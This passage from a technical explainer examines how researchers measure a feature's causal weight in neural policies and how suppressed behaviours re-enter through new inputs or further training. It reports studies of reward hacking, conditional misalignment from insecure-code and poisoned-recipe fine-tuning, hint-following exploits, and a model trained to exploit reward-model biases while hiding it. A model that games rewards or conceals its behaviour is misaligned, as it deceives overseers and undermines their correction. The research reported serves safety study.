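Suppose an action has a probability of 1%, and a feature with w = 3 is inactive in every test. Ablating the feature changes nothing, but adding one unit of it raises the action's probability to about 17%. A researcher who relied on ablation would record the feature as unused, even though a new kind of input could activate it.

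Recording a feature's activity takes little compute, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) recommends doing it before any intervention. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 known features into 8 dimensions and reconstruct them, and the network represented 22 of them well. He then trained SAEs on the compressed activations, matched each known feature to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, and presented the known feature alone 500 times to check whether the match became active.

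In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matches were never active. Only one of those 17 met the usual standard for a good match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, although the paper's abstract describes them as meeting it. When Bal repeated the work with stricter control over the computation, 3 of the 18 good matches in the poor SAE were never active, as were 2 of the 22 in a well-trained one. In GPT-2 small, a real language model, 1 of 7 matches was never active, under a looser standard for matching.

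The two failures in the well-trained SAE had nearly perfect similarity scores. The toy network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one feature for each pair. Because SAE activity can't be negative, each SAE feature responded to only one member of its pair. Ablating it on inputs containing the other member had exactly zero effect, but forcing it on with a negative sign moved the matching output 310 times as much as the average other output in one case and 203 times as much in the other.

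In these cases, the zero effect measured by ablation came from the SAE. The toy network represented the silent feature well and reproduced it in its output. The sign matters in steering too. An early version of Bal's code steered only in the positive direction and measured an effect of exactly zero for a feature with a reversed match. Steering in both directions avoids this error.

### Contribution to reward

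Intervening on every component of a large network is slow, so it is tempting to read each component's importance from the network's arithmetic. A reward model makes this easy. Each layer adds the output of an attention block and of a feed-forward block to a running total, and the final score is a weighted sum of that total. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, the score therefore splits exactly into contributions:

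r = w·h₀ + Σ (w·attentionₗ + w·feedforwardₗ) + b

Here h₀ is the starting representation of the text, w is the weight vector that turns the total into a score, b is a constant, and the sum runs over the layers l. Nadaf tested whether components with larger contributions also have larger causal effects in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with 64 components. Nadaf patched each component in turn, copying its activity from the run on the rejected response into the run on the preferred one, then computed the rank correlation between the size of the contributions and the effect of patching.

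| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

Contribution size did not predict causal effect, and for Skywork the correlation was slightly negative. But each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, and both networks are reward models, not policies. The test shows that contribution size can be a poor guide to causal effect, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

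On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward blocks contributed most (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward units), but patching late blocks had almost no effect. Patching the first two layers had the largest effects, up to 30.31 units. Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, meaning that parallel paths can compensate for a late block but nothing can for an early one.

Redundancy probably isn't the whole explanation, because no later layer can compensate for the last layer's feed-forward block. That block may contribute nearly as much to the rejected response, in which case swapping the two contributions would change little. The figure of 30.31 is also suspiciously large, because Skywork's scores for preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness differed by only 6.4 units on average. The patch may have put the network in a state that no real response produces. The library's check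 for patched activity far from the normal range could help test this.

A feature's contribution to predicted reward can have the wrong sign. Suppose every CoinRun level ends with a coin and a long wall, and the agent's predicted chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The predictions would be the same, but in the second case the wall would appear to predict failure.

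A feature can also change predicted reward without changing the agent's behavior. In one frame, the CoinRun agent's network misidentified the agent itself as a buzzsaw, and its estimated chance of success fell from 94% to 85%. The error was too brief to affect the agent's actions.

### How redundancy hides a feature's influence

Redundant features can each appear to have no causal weight even though the policy depends on them together. For example, the coding assistant might have two internal signals against disabling a test, either of which is enough to prevent it.

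| Signal A | Signal B | Probability of disabling the test |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1% |
| Off | On | 1% |
| On | Off | 1% |
| Off | Off | 50% |

When both signals are on, ablating either one changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero, but ablating both raises the probability by 49 points. Patching in both directions can reveal the problem. Turning signal A off in a run where both are on has no effect, but turning it on in a run where both are off lowers the probability from 50% to 1%.

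Each of the two signals here is fully effective alone. The short commit message, by contrast, had little weight because the assistant had first learned to avoid disabled tests through another feature. Removing that feature as well would not reveal a dependence on message length.

A milder version occurs when the signals' effects on the log-odds add up. If each signal lowers the log-odds by 4.6 from an even chance, the probability of disabling the test is about 1% with one signal and 0.01% with both. Ablating one of the two therefore raises the probability by only about 1 point, although it raises the log-odds by 4.6, the same amount as ablating the other afterwards. When an action is very rare or nearly certain, the change in log-odds is worth reporting along with the change in probability.

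Testing features in groups finds more of these dependences, but the number of groups grows quickly, and a hundred features already form 4,950 pairs. If all the copies come from one part of the input, editing that part removes them together, as making the buzzsaws invisible did.

### Features that only seem influential

Patching can also make an unused feature look important. Researchers usually don't know in advance which direction represents a feature, so they search for one that produces the expected change in output when patched. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this search can combine two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. They call the result a parasite feature.

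Their thought experiment adds a neuron to a language model to encode whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The rest of the network doesn't use this neuron. Suppose its value is −2 for a man and +2 for a woman, and that another direction, which the network does use, is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one. "The man" is then represented as (−2, −1) and "the woman" as (+2, −1).

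We can now patch from "the woman" to "the man" along the diagonal (1, 1). The two inputs differ by (4, 0), and the component of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2). Adding it to (−2, −1) gives (0, +1), so the network continues "the man" with a plural verb. The patch makes gender seem to control the verb, although the network never reads the gender neuron.

Sutter and colleagues found similar behaviour in real models. In Pythia-1B, they trained a patch that made the verb singular or plural depending on the subject's gender, a rule that English doesn't have. They also studied two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where the feature was whether the ones digits produce a carry. Patching this feature from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a patch that controlled the tens digit this way, but it too seems to have combined unrelated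 directions.

Ablation supported this diagnosis. Removing the two dimensions that the patch used left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. The drop was slightly larger than for most random choices, so the dimensions may contribute slightly to accuracy. Sutter and colleagues also note that language models can compensate for ablated parts, so a small drop is strong evidence of disuse but not proof.

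The experiments used patches that were somewhat more flexible than standard ones, which worked less well on both tasks. The paper proves that standard patches can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions.

Steering can also mislead. When Nadaf added a direction for verbosity or for confidence to the activations of Skywork, a reward model, the reward rose. But when Skywork scored pairs of answers, the longer and the more confident versions got lower scores. There were only three pairs for length and two for confidence, so the conflict might be noise, or the directions might include other features that raise the reward.

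### When a feature predicts success but doesn't help to produce it

A feature can correlate with success in logged data without being useful as a target. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested this in simulation with Octo-Base, a robot policy. In a small pilot, some of the policy's SAE features were associated with success. The researchers then generated several candidate action sequences at each point and chose the one that scored highest on those features.

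The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes. Choosing sequences at random or by random features also gave one success in four. The robot succeeded in all four episodes with the unmodified policy, and in three with the researchers' sampling procedure without the feature scores.

This doesn't establish that the features have low causal weight. The experiment used them only to choose among actions the policy had already proposed, and never changed a feature inside the network. Since random selection did equally badly, reranking itself may have caused the failures. With four episodes per method, the difference between one success and three could also be due to chance. The result is better read as a warning that a feature's association with reward may not hold when actions are selected using that feature.

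### What a low score justifies

A well-supported finding that a feature has low causal weight shows only that, in one version of the policy and on a particular set of inputs, changing the feature by a given amount changed particular actions by less than a stated threshold. Ablation alone can't support this finding. The experimenter also needs to confirm that the feature was active, or steer with it in both directions at strengths that occur naturally. They should then check for redundant copies of the feature by editing inputs or ablating whole groups of features.

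Finding that a feature carries little causal weight justifies leaving it out of an explanation of the policy's current behaviour. If the feature also correlates with low reward, it belongs on a watch list of unused features worth testing again. The finding doesn't justify deleting the feature from the network or assuming that it will stay unused. After Yeung and Ramaswamy trained their model to increase the probe's score, steering along the probe's direction changed accuracy by an estimated 8 points.

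## Re-entry when the inputs change

A causal-weight score is an average over the inputs that the experimenter tested. If the network's parameters stay fixed, so does its response to each kind of input, and deployment changes only how often each kind occurs:

average effect = Σ (share of inputs of each kind × the feature's effect on that kind)

A feature can gain influence without further training, but only if the network already depends on it in a way that the tested inputs rarely or never revealed. This can happen when the feature becomes more common, when another feature that had the same effect disappears, or when the feature appears in a combination that training never included.

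### The feature becomes more frequent

Suppose a "do not edit" comment makes the coding assistant 50 percentage points more likely to abandon a task, but only one task in 1,000 contains the comment. Deleting the comment would lower the rate of abandoned tasks by 0.05 points, which could easily be mistaken for no effect. In a new codebase where 20% of tasks contain the comment, the same deletion would lower the rate by 10 points. Someone who thought to insert the comment into ordinary tasks could have discovered the dependence in advance.

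Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model may give only safe responses in a small test and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests. They estimate each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, and find that the largest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. These forecasts assume that the new queries are of the same sort as those sampled, so they could fail if the mix of queries changes.

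Rare inputs also do little to correct a policy during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varied the share of training levels in which a proxy goal and the true goal call for different behaviour. When this share is 1%, an agent that follows the proxy loses reward in at most 1% of training levels, but it could fail in most levels at deployment. In a game called Cheese in the Corner, agents learned the true goal even at 1% if the training methods favoured levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible reward (high regret). With ordinary sampling of levels, agents failed to learn the true goal at shares where these methods succeeded.

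### A feature that did the same work disappears

Suppose two features, A and B, each lower the log-odds that the coding assistant disables a test, starting from an even chance. B's influence when A goes missing depends on how strongly the policy responds to B:

| Reduction in log-odds from A | Reduction in log-odds from B | B's causal weight with A present | B's causal weight with A missing |
|---|---|---|---|
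| 4.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 points | 1.2 points |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 8 points | 41 points |
| 4.6 | 4.6 | 1 point | 49 points |

B looks almost unused in both the top and bottom rows while A is present. In the top row, the policy hardly responds to B, so B stays weak. In the bottom row, A hides B's influence, as with the redundant signals described earlier, but measuring B's effect in log-odds would reveal that influence before A disappears.

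Components of language models compensate for one another in a similar way. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer causes another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across the whole range of pretraining text, though it was imperfect and noisy. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), the coupling between the components already exists in the intact model. If so, experimenters could perhaps find it before removing anything. But these studies removed components from the network, which a change of inputs would not do.

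Refusal training in language models offers a closer parallel. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained a Llama model to refuse harmful queries, which also contain harmless wording. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial includes the phrase "create a video". The harmful intent is reason enough to refuse, so the phrase probably makes little difference while the intent is there. The researchers then used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from the queries and keep the rest. The model refused 3.6% of these harmless queries before training and all of them afterwards. When its training also included ordinary queries with helpful answers, it refused 71%.

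Some of these refusals reflect general reluctance, because a model trained on a similar mixture also refused 96% of grade-school maths problems. The better evidence that wording matters is that refusals fell from 71% to 45% as GPT-4o rewrote the harmless queries to be less like the originals. Xue and colleagues did not measure the wording's causal weight when the harmful intent was present, so we are assuming that it started low.

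### A combination that training never included

A policy may also respond to a feature in a new context because training never showed that the feature was irrelevant there. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that takes a book from a shelf. It should pull the book out horizontally, or vertically if another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with one background colour. In tests with the colour associated with horizontal pulling, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and the top book fell. It succeeded in 44% of trials, compared with 84% after the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations. Stacked books with that background colour were probably rare in training rather than absent.

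Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to code, sometimes with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the instruction, and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. Without the instruction, the rates were at most 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even for mixtures with up to 90% insecure code. The mixtures apparently contained no general questions in a code format.

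The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that were for fish dishes contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

### Search tags on maths problems

Yang and colleagues tested how tool-use policies trained with reinforcement learning respond to a new combination of inputs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 30 steps, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In each of the runs below, one search-related tag appeared in training on all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. The researchers then added the tag to harder maths problems from the same source as the training problems, and to grade-school problems from a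 different source. None of these problems needed a web search.

| Tag | Search rate on harder maths, without and with the tag | Search rate on grade-school maths, without and with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7%, 22.6% | 0.9%, 40.1% |
| Instruction to put the answer in a marked field | 1.7%, 23.4% | 0.0%, 9.5% |
| Reference label | 1.8%, 9.5% | 1.2%, 21.3% |

In models trained without any tags, adding a tag raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points. The increases in the table therefore come from training with the tag, not from a prior association between, say, a web-index label and searching.

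The tag may have had little causal weight on the factual questions, because the model had good reason to search there anyway. Yang and colleagues don't report measuring this. On a maths problem, the tag remains but the need to search, which could prompt a search without the tag, is gone. This combination of features is also new.

Checking only final answers could easily miss the problem. The model searched on 40% of grade-school problems with the web-index label, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without it. The answer-field instruction caused fewer searches, yet accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 81.6%.

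The researchers also retrained the model with the answer-field instruction added to some maths problems. When 80% of the examples with the instruction were factual and the rest were maths, the instruction still raised searches on harder maths by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. They suggest a threshold near 80%. Each figure comes from a single training run with one tag, so the threshold could well differ elsewhere.

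To address this, Yang and colleagues add a penalty of 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call. A language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. After training with this penalty, none of the three tags raised searches by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on the maths problems held up or improved. However, the paper gives search rates for the retrained models only on maths problems. A model that had stopped searching would also do well on that test, so it would help to know how often the retrained models still searched on factual questions.

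### How a policy's habits create correlations

In these experiments, the researchers or their data kept certain combinations rare or absent. A policy can do the same through its own behaviour, by always taking the same route and never seeing the alternatives. This is policy confounding, which *Bad Habits* illustrates with a grid world called the Frozen T-Maze. A green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals, at the far end, is correct. The agent sees the signal only once but can remember it, and it sees its location at every step. The correct goal earns +1, the wrong one costs 1, and each step costs 0.1. Training proceeds roughly as follows:

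1. At first the agent wanders, so its location says nothing about the signal, and it has to remember the signal to choose the correct goal.
2. The agent learns short routes to the goals. It settles on an upper route after a green signal and a lower route after a purple one.
3. Location now reveals what the signal was. The agent can stop using the signal after its first move and still reach the correct goal every time.
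4. In the test maze, a patch of ice pushes the agent from one route to the other. The agent continues from its new location to the wrong goal.

The researchers confirmed this by comparing the agent's action probabilities before and after they changed the signal in its memory. After 10,000 training steps, the change had a strong effect near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it had almost no effect there, although the signal mattered more than ever at the starting position.

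The formal definition compares what happens along the policy's usual routes with what happens under intervention. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the policy's representation keeps. The policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and action a:

Rπ(Φ(s), a) ≠ Rπ(do(Φ(s)), a)

The left side is the reward in states the policy visits. The "do" on the right means setting Φ(s) by intervention and considering every state that shares those values, including states the policy never visits. In the maze, if Φ(s) is the location of the green goal, the left side is +1 because the trained agent goes there only after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1 because the signal could have been either colour. It also counts as policy confounding if the same inequality holds for the next state instead of the reward.

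The feature that takes over may even be irrelevant to the task. *Bad Habits* describes an agent that always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, so it could choose every action by reading a clock.

The failure depends on how narrow the training experience is. PPO, which trains only on episodes from the current policy, did well in the test maze at first and then got worse as its routes became fixed. DQN, which also trains on stored episodes from earlier policies, kept working when it stored the last 100,000 steps but got worse when it stored only 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the failure in this maze, but not in another grid world, Key2Door.

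In the icy maze, the signal becomes useful again once the agent has slipped, but it does not regain its influence because the agent's network no longer responds to it there. Re-entry through new inputs therefore requires a dependence that the network already has, and only further training can create a new one.

### The advantage function

In a follow-up, Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, asks whether a common part of reinforcement learning can weaken these habits. A policy-gradient method can scale its push toward an action by the action's value Q, the expected sum of later rewards. Alternatively, it can use the advantage, which is Q minus V, the average value of the states that look the same to the policy. If P is the probability of a particular state and action among all those that look the same, and Q̃ is the average value of the others, then:

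V = P × Q + (1 − P) × Q̃

advantage = Q − V = (1 − P) × (Q − Q̃)

The factor (1 − P) shrinks the advantage of common cases and leaves rare ones near full size.

In Key2Door, the agent must fetch a key from one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other. An agent that always fetches the key can learn to walk up to the door and open it without checking whether it has the key. Moving right in the last cell has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. Suau calculated the corresponding advantages for an agent that sees only its location:

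| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key in the last cell | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | +0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | +0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | +0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, every visit with the key pushes the agent toward moving right at full strength, and a visit without the key doesn't push against it. With advantages, the common visits with the key give almost no push, while the rare visits without it give a strong one. Both methods give the same gradient when averaged over unlimited data, but they can differ on a real training batch, which may contain no visits without the key.

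Suau trained agents in Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and a third grid world, with ten runs for each setting. Agents trained on Q-values learned to ignore the key or signal and failed when something forced them off their usual route. Agents trained on advantages generally kept using the key or signal and did well. In the Frozen T-Maze, they also kept taking varied routes, which makes location a less reliable proxy. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the routes rather than directly from the scaling.

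The effect depends on the implementation. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, and agents trained that way in Key2Door did poorly off their usual route. This may explain why PPO failed in *Bad Habits* even though it uses advantages. GRPO also divides by a standard deviation, but Suau tested only PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler method. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in two of the grid worlds but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

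Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks. The analysis assumes that states and actions are discrete and that Q is estimated at least partly from complete episodes. If a network estimated Q from the same limited representation, the formula would no longer hold in this form.

### What carries over to features that correlate with low reward

Most of the features that gained influence or misled a policy in the reinforcement learning experiments had a positive correlation with reward:

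| Feature | Correlation with reward in training | Result on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Search tags on factual questions | Positive, judging by accuracy | Needless searches rose by 8 to 39 points |
| Location on the usual route in the grid worlds | Positive | Agents followed it and failed |
| Not having the key in Key2Door | Negative, but not spurious | Agents trained on Q-values ignored it and failed |
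| Tags on maths problems | Negative, judging by accuracy | Little change in Python calls on factual questions |

The supervised experiments had no reward, so no feature could correlate with it. In *Conditional misalignment*, the code format occurred with responses that were bad by the designers' standard, but training taught the models to imitate those responses. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, the harmless wording occurred in queries for which a helpful answer would be bad. This wording is the closest example of a negatively associated feature gaining influence when the inputs change, though it made the model refuse.

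The tags on maths problems are the most direct test of the negative case, and they did not re-enter the policy. Yang and colleagues put six tags on maths problems, one per training run, and then moved each to factual questions. In every run, the tag changed Python calls by at most 3 points more than it did in a model trained without the tag. A count of Python calls would miss a tag that taught the model not to search, but a large drop in searches is unlikely, because the model needed search to do well on the factual questions and its accuracy was 57.2% with the notebook header and 55.2% without it. However, a model that had learned to use Python well might have formed an association with the tags.

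Shares and effects are calculated the same way for either sign of correlation, but the reasons to expect a hidden dependence differ. A tag that accompanies a successful search can gain weight along with searching. A feature that only marks hard tasks does not gain weight this way, and in a linear softmax policy its causal weight is zero on every input, so it cannot re-enter when the inputs change. Features that the policy learned to avoid and now seldom encounters are likelier candidates, as are strong signals against a bad action when another signal already prevents that action and so hides their effect.

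## Re-entry through further training

Further training can create a dependence that the network did not already have, which new inputs cannot do. How quickly it does so depends partly on what earlier training left in the network. When a policy stops producing a behaviour, the network may have lost the features behind that behaviour, or it may still compute them without acting on them. If it still computes them, later training has less to rebuild.

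### Suppression in an artificial grammar

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied this with small transformers trained on an artificial language whose rules they knew completely. Each 16-token sentence starts as a single symbol and grows over four rounds, with every symbol expanding into a pair in each round. In the main experiment, each symbol has six synonymous pairs it can expand into at each level. No two symbols share a pair, so someone who knows the rules can work back from a sentence to the symbols that produced it.

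The researchers trained the network on the full language, then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and fine-tuned it on sentences that used only the other three. They left the deleted rules out of the data but didn't penalize them. During fine-tuning, they measured how often the network used a deleted rule in the sentences it generated. They also replaced one kept rule in a sentence with a deleted synonym and checked whether the network's internal activity stayed the same.

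The share of deleted rules in the network's output soon fell from about 50% to almost zero. But its internal activity barely differed between deleted rules and their synonyms until fine-tuning had continued for orders of magnitude longer. During that time, the network could still use deleted rules that appeared earlier in a sentence to predict what came next, although it almost never produced one.

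Even when Luo and colleagues gave the network the first half of a sentence with deleted rules in it, the network almost always used kept rules when it wrote the second half.

### Why the representation fades slowly

The output and the representation also responded differently to the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. Adam, the training algorithm, changes each parameter by roughly η per step, however large the gradient is. If the changes all go the same way, the parameter moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their direction is random, it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore:

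steady push: t ≈ d/η

random drift: t ≈ (d/η)²

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make a change take 10 times as long if a steady push causes it, and 100 times as long if random drift does. Across three learning rates spanning a factor of ten, the time taken to lose the behaviour scaled as expected for a steady push, while the time taken to lose the representation scaled as expected for random drift.

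Another test used a training loss that did not push down tokens that were already very improbable. The deleted rules stopped becoming rarer, but their representation faded on the same schedule as before, so random drift seems to have eroded it without continued suppression. Pulling the parameters back toward their values before fine-tuning delayed the fading, or prevented it if the pull was strong enough. Strong weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero, made the representation fade sooner.

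### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues then retrained the network on the full language, starting from different points in the fine-tuning. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the expansions at a given level, and compared this with the number of steps a freshly initialized network needed.

| Level of the rules | Retraining after suppression, with the representation intact | Retraining after the representation was lost |
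|---|---|---|
| Top | Faster than a fresh network | Faster |
| Two middle levels | Faster | Slower |
| Bottom, which produces the visible tokens | Slower | Slower |

At the upper levels, a fresh network must learn structure that the fine-tuned network still has. The bottom rules are simple enough for a fresh network to learn in very few steps, while the fine-tuned network must first undo their suppression. The relearning results come from a single training run.

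Relearning took longer after longer fine-tuning, and this increase began while the representation was still intact. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, so retraining had more to undo. The linear softmax policy behaves similarly. If supervised examples never show a behaviour that has probability p, training pushes its log-odds down with strength p, which shrinks as the behaviour becomes rare but never reaches zero. With small, plain gradient steps, each tenfold increase in the length of training eventually lowers the log-odds by about 2.3.

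A similar pattern appeared in a 34-million-parameter model trained on English and French text and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representation of French deteriorated only after about 100. Retraining on both languages restored French immediately if it began before that point, but much less readily if it began later. Results were similar for English and Turkish. In two larger models that write code, this delay between losing the behavior and losing the representation appeared only in limited cases. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the timescales might be different under reinforcement learning.

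### Suppressing misbehaviour in larger models

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained language models to misbehave, suppressed the misbehaviour in several ways, and tested how well the suppression survived further training. They used two tasks.

In the narrow-cue task, a model learned to follow hints that pointed to a wrong answer on multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen option E. The exploit rate is how often adding a hint makes the model switch to the wrong answer on questions it gets right without one. This is close to the hint's causal weight, although it counts only switches to the wrong answer, and only on those questions. GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate was 26% before training on the hints and 70% after.

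In the broad task, the model trained on code with security flaws and then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. A language model judged 29.5% of the answers to be misaligned.

The researchers compared three main methods of suppression:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate good answers. For the narrow task, these were correct solutions to questions that included a misleading hint.
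- **GRPO** rewards the model's own good answers, and its training signal fades once the model seldom misbehaves.
- **PEARL** (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) adds harder starting points to GRPO. It cuts off recorded bad answers at random places, has the model continue them, and rewards continuations that recover. Rewards are compared only among continuations from the same starting point, so the easy cases don't drown out the hard ones.

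He and colleagues tested durability by training the suppressed models either on more of the data that had caused the misbehaviour or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. In the narrow task, GPT-OSS-20B had these exploit rates:

| Method | After suppression | After 500 misbehaviour examples | After 2,000 misbehaviour examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
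| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL's suppression of the exploit lasted best, but even unrelated training roughly doubled the exploit rate for every method. The original model already followed 26% of hints, so unrelated training may have moved the suppressed models back toward that behaviour rather than reviving what they learned from the misbehaviour data.

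The broad task allows a comparison with the original model, which had never learned the misbehaviour. The table shows the share of misaligned answers as each model trained on flawed code. On this task, GRPO and PEARL both began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Before further training | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
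| Suppressed by supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Suppressed by GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Suppressed by PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The suppressed models relearned the misbehaviour more slowly than the original model learned it, unlike the upper levels of the grammar. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the suppressed models had also trained on safety examples and the original model had not. Still, it provides no evidence that past misbehaviour makes a model easier to corrupt again.

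Unrelated training didn't bring back the broad misbehaviour either. After supervised training had suppressed it, training on unrelated data lowered the share of misaligned answers from 3.6% to 0.9%. OpenAI likewise reports that a little further fine-tuning can reverse this kind of misalignment, even when the data is unrelated to its cause.

### Where PEARL's advantage breaks down

In the narrow task with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, PEARL had a lower exploit rate than supervised fine-tuning immediately after suppression (1.6% against 3.9%). After further training on 500 misbehaviour examples, both rates were about 7.5%, and after 2,000, supervised fine-tuning held up better. The exploit rate immediately after suppression was therefore a poor predictor of how long the suppression would last. He and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning did well because its examples target the hint directly.

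On Qwen3-4B, GRPO without an initial round of supervised fine-tuning failed, with an exploit rate of 74.8% and only 25.1% of questions answered correctly without hints. Unrelated reasoning training then reduced the exploit rate to 5.2%, so further training can remove a dependence as well as restore one. In the narrow task, when GPT-OSS-20B was trained on 2,000 misbehaviour examples at five times the normal learning rate, all the methods did much worse and their usual ordering no longer held.

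PEARL also uses up to three times as many sampled responses as ordinary GRPO. In a broad-task comparison with equal numbers of responses and no initial supervised fine-tuning, GRPO gave misaligned answers 1.5% of the time after training on 18,000 examples of flawed code, and PEARL 0.12%. GRPO's rate was far below the 6.3% in the table.

PEARL's durability seems to require training on the model's own attempts to recover, because the harder starting points do not explain it by themselves. A supervised method that trained on good endings to the same kind of cut-off answers reached an exploit rate of 35.4% after 2,000 misbehaviour examples in the narrow task, about the same as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

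### Rewarding a rare behaviour

These durability tests used supervised examples, which can restore a behaviour even if the policy no longer produces it. In a two-action policy, supervised examples of an action with a probability of 1% give a gradient of 0.99 on its log-odds. Rewarding the action in reinforcement learning gives a gradient a hundredth as large on average, because the policy rarely tries it.

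*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a possible example. The researchers added one bias at a time to the reward, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves, and trained a policy on each biased reward. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, the policy did not learn to exploit the bias. They suspect that the policy produced the favoured behaviour too rarely and might have needed much more training to discover it.

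### Entry by generalization

A feature can also gain influence when training rewards other features that the network associates with it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models while hiding that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They fine-tuned the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places.
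2. They used DPO to make the model prefer responses that exploited more of these biases. They held out five biases and removed any training example in which one of the five appeared or could have applied.
3. They used DPO again to teach the model not to reveal what it was doing.

The second step, DPO, made the model exploit the held-out biases more often, as well as the ones it had trained on. No preference pair had rewarded the held-out biases, but the documents had described them together with the others. The model didn't generalize to the held-out biases when it was instead trained only to imitate high-reward responses. DPO may have worked better because contrasting the responses isolates what the biased ones have in common.

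A simple model can explain how this happens. Let the log-odds of showing feature k be:

bₖ + wₖ + g × sₖ

Here bₖ is the starting level and wₖ is a weight for that feature alone. The association sₖ is positive if the network represents the feature as something that reward models rate highly, and all the features share g, the weight on this association. DPO on the other features raises g but leaves a held-out feature's wₖ unchanged. If 46 features appear equally often in training and each has an association of 1, the initial push on g is 46 times the push on any single wₖ, so most of the learning also affects the held-out features.

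Suppose a held-out feature appears in 10% of responses and g rises by 2.3. Its rate rises to about 53% if sₖ is 1 and stays at 10% if sₖ is 0. If sₖ is −1, meaning the network associates the feature with low reward, the rate falls to about 1%. Generalization could therefore let such a feature influence the policy by making the policy avoid it.

Sheshadri and colleagues found some evidence of a shared representation. One SAE feature was active where the model quoted a country's population, used needless decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, and also on the documents that described the biases. But in the original model the feature was active on chemistry and other technical text, and its activity doesn't establish that it caused any of these behaviours.

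Another bias described in the documents is that reward models give extremely low scores to responses that admit that flaws in RLHF may have affected a model's behaviour. After the second training step, the model still made such admissions under automated questioning. In one conversation, it made an admission while explaining that reward models penalize them heavily. Only the third step, which trained against admissions directly, reduced them to almost zero.

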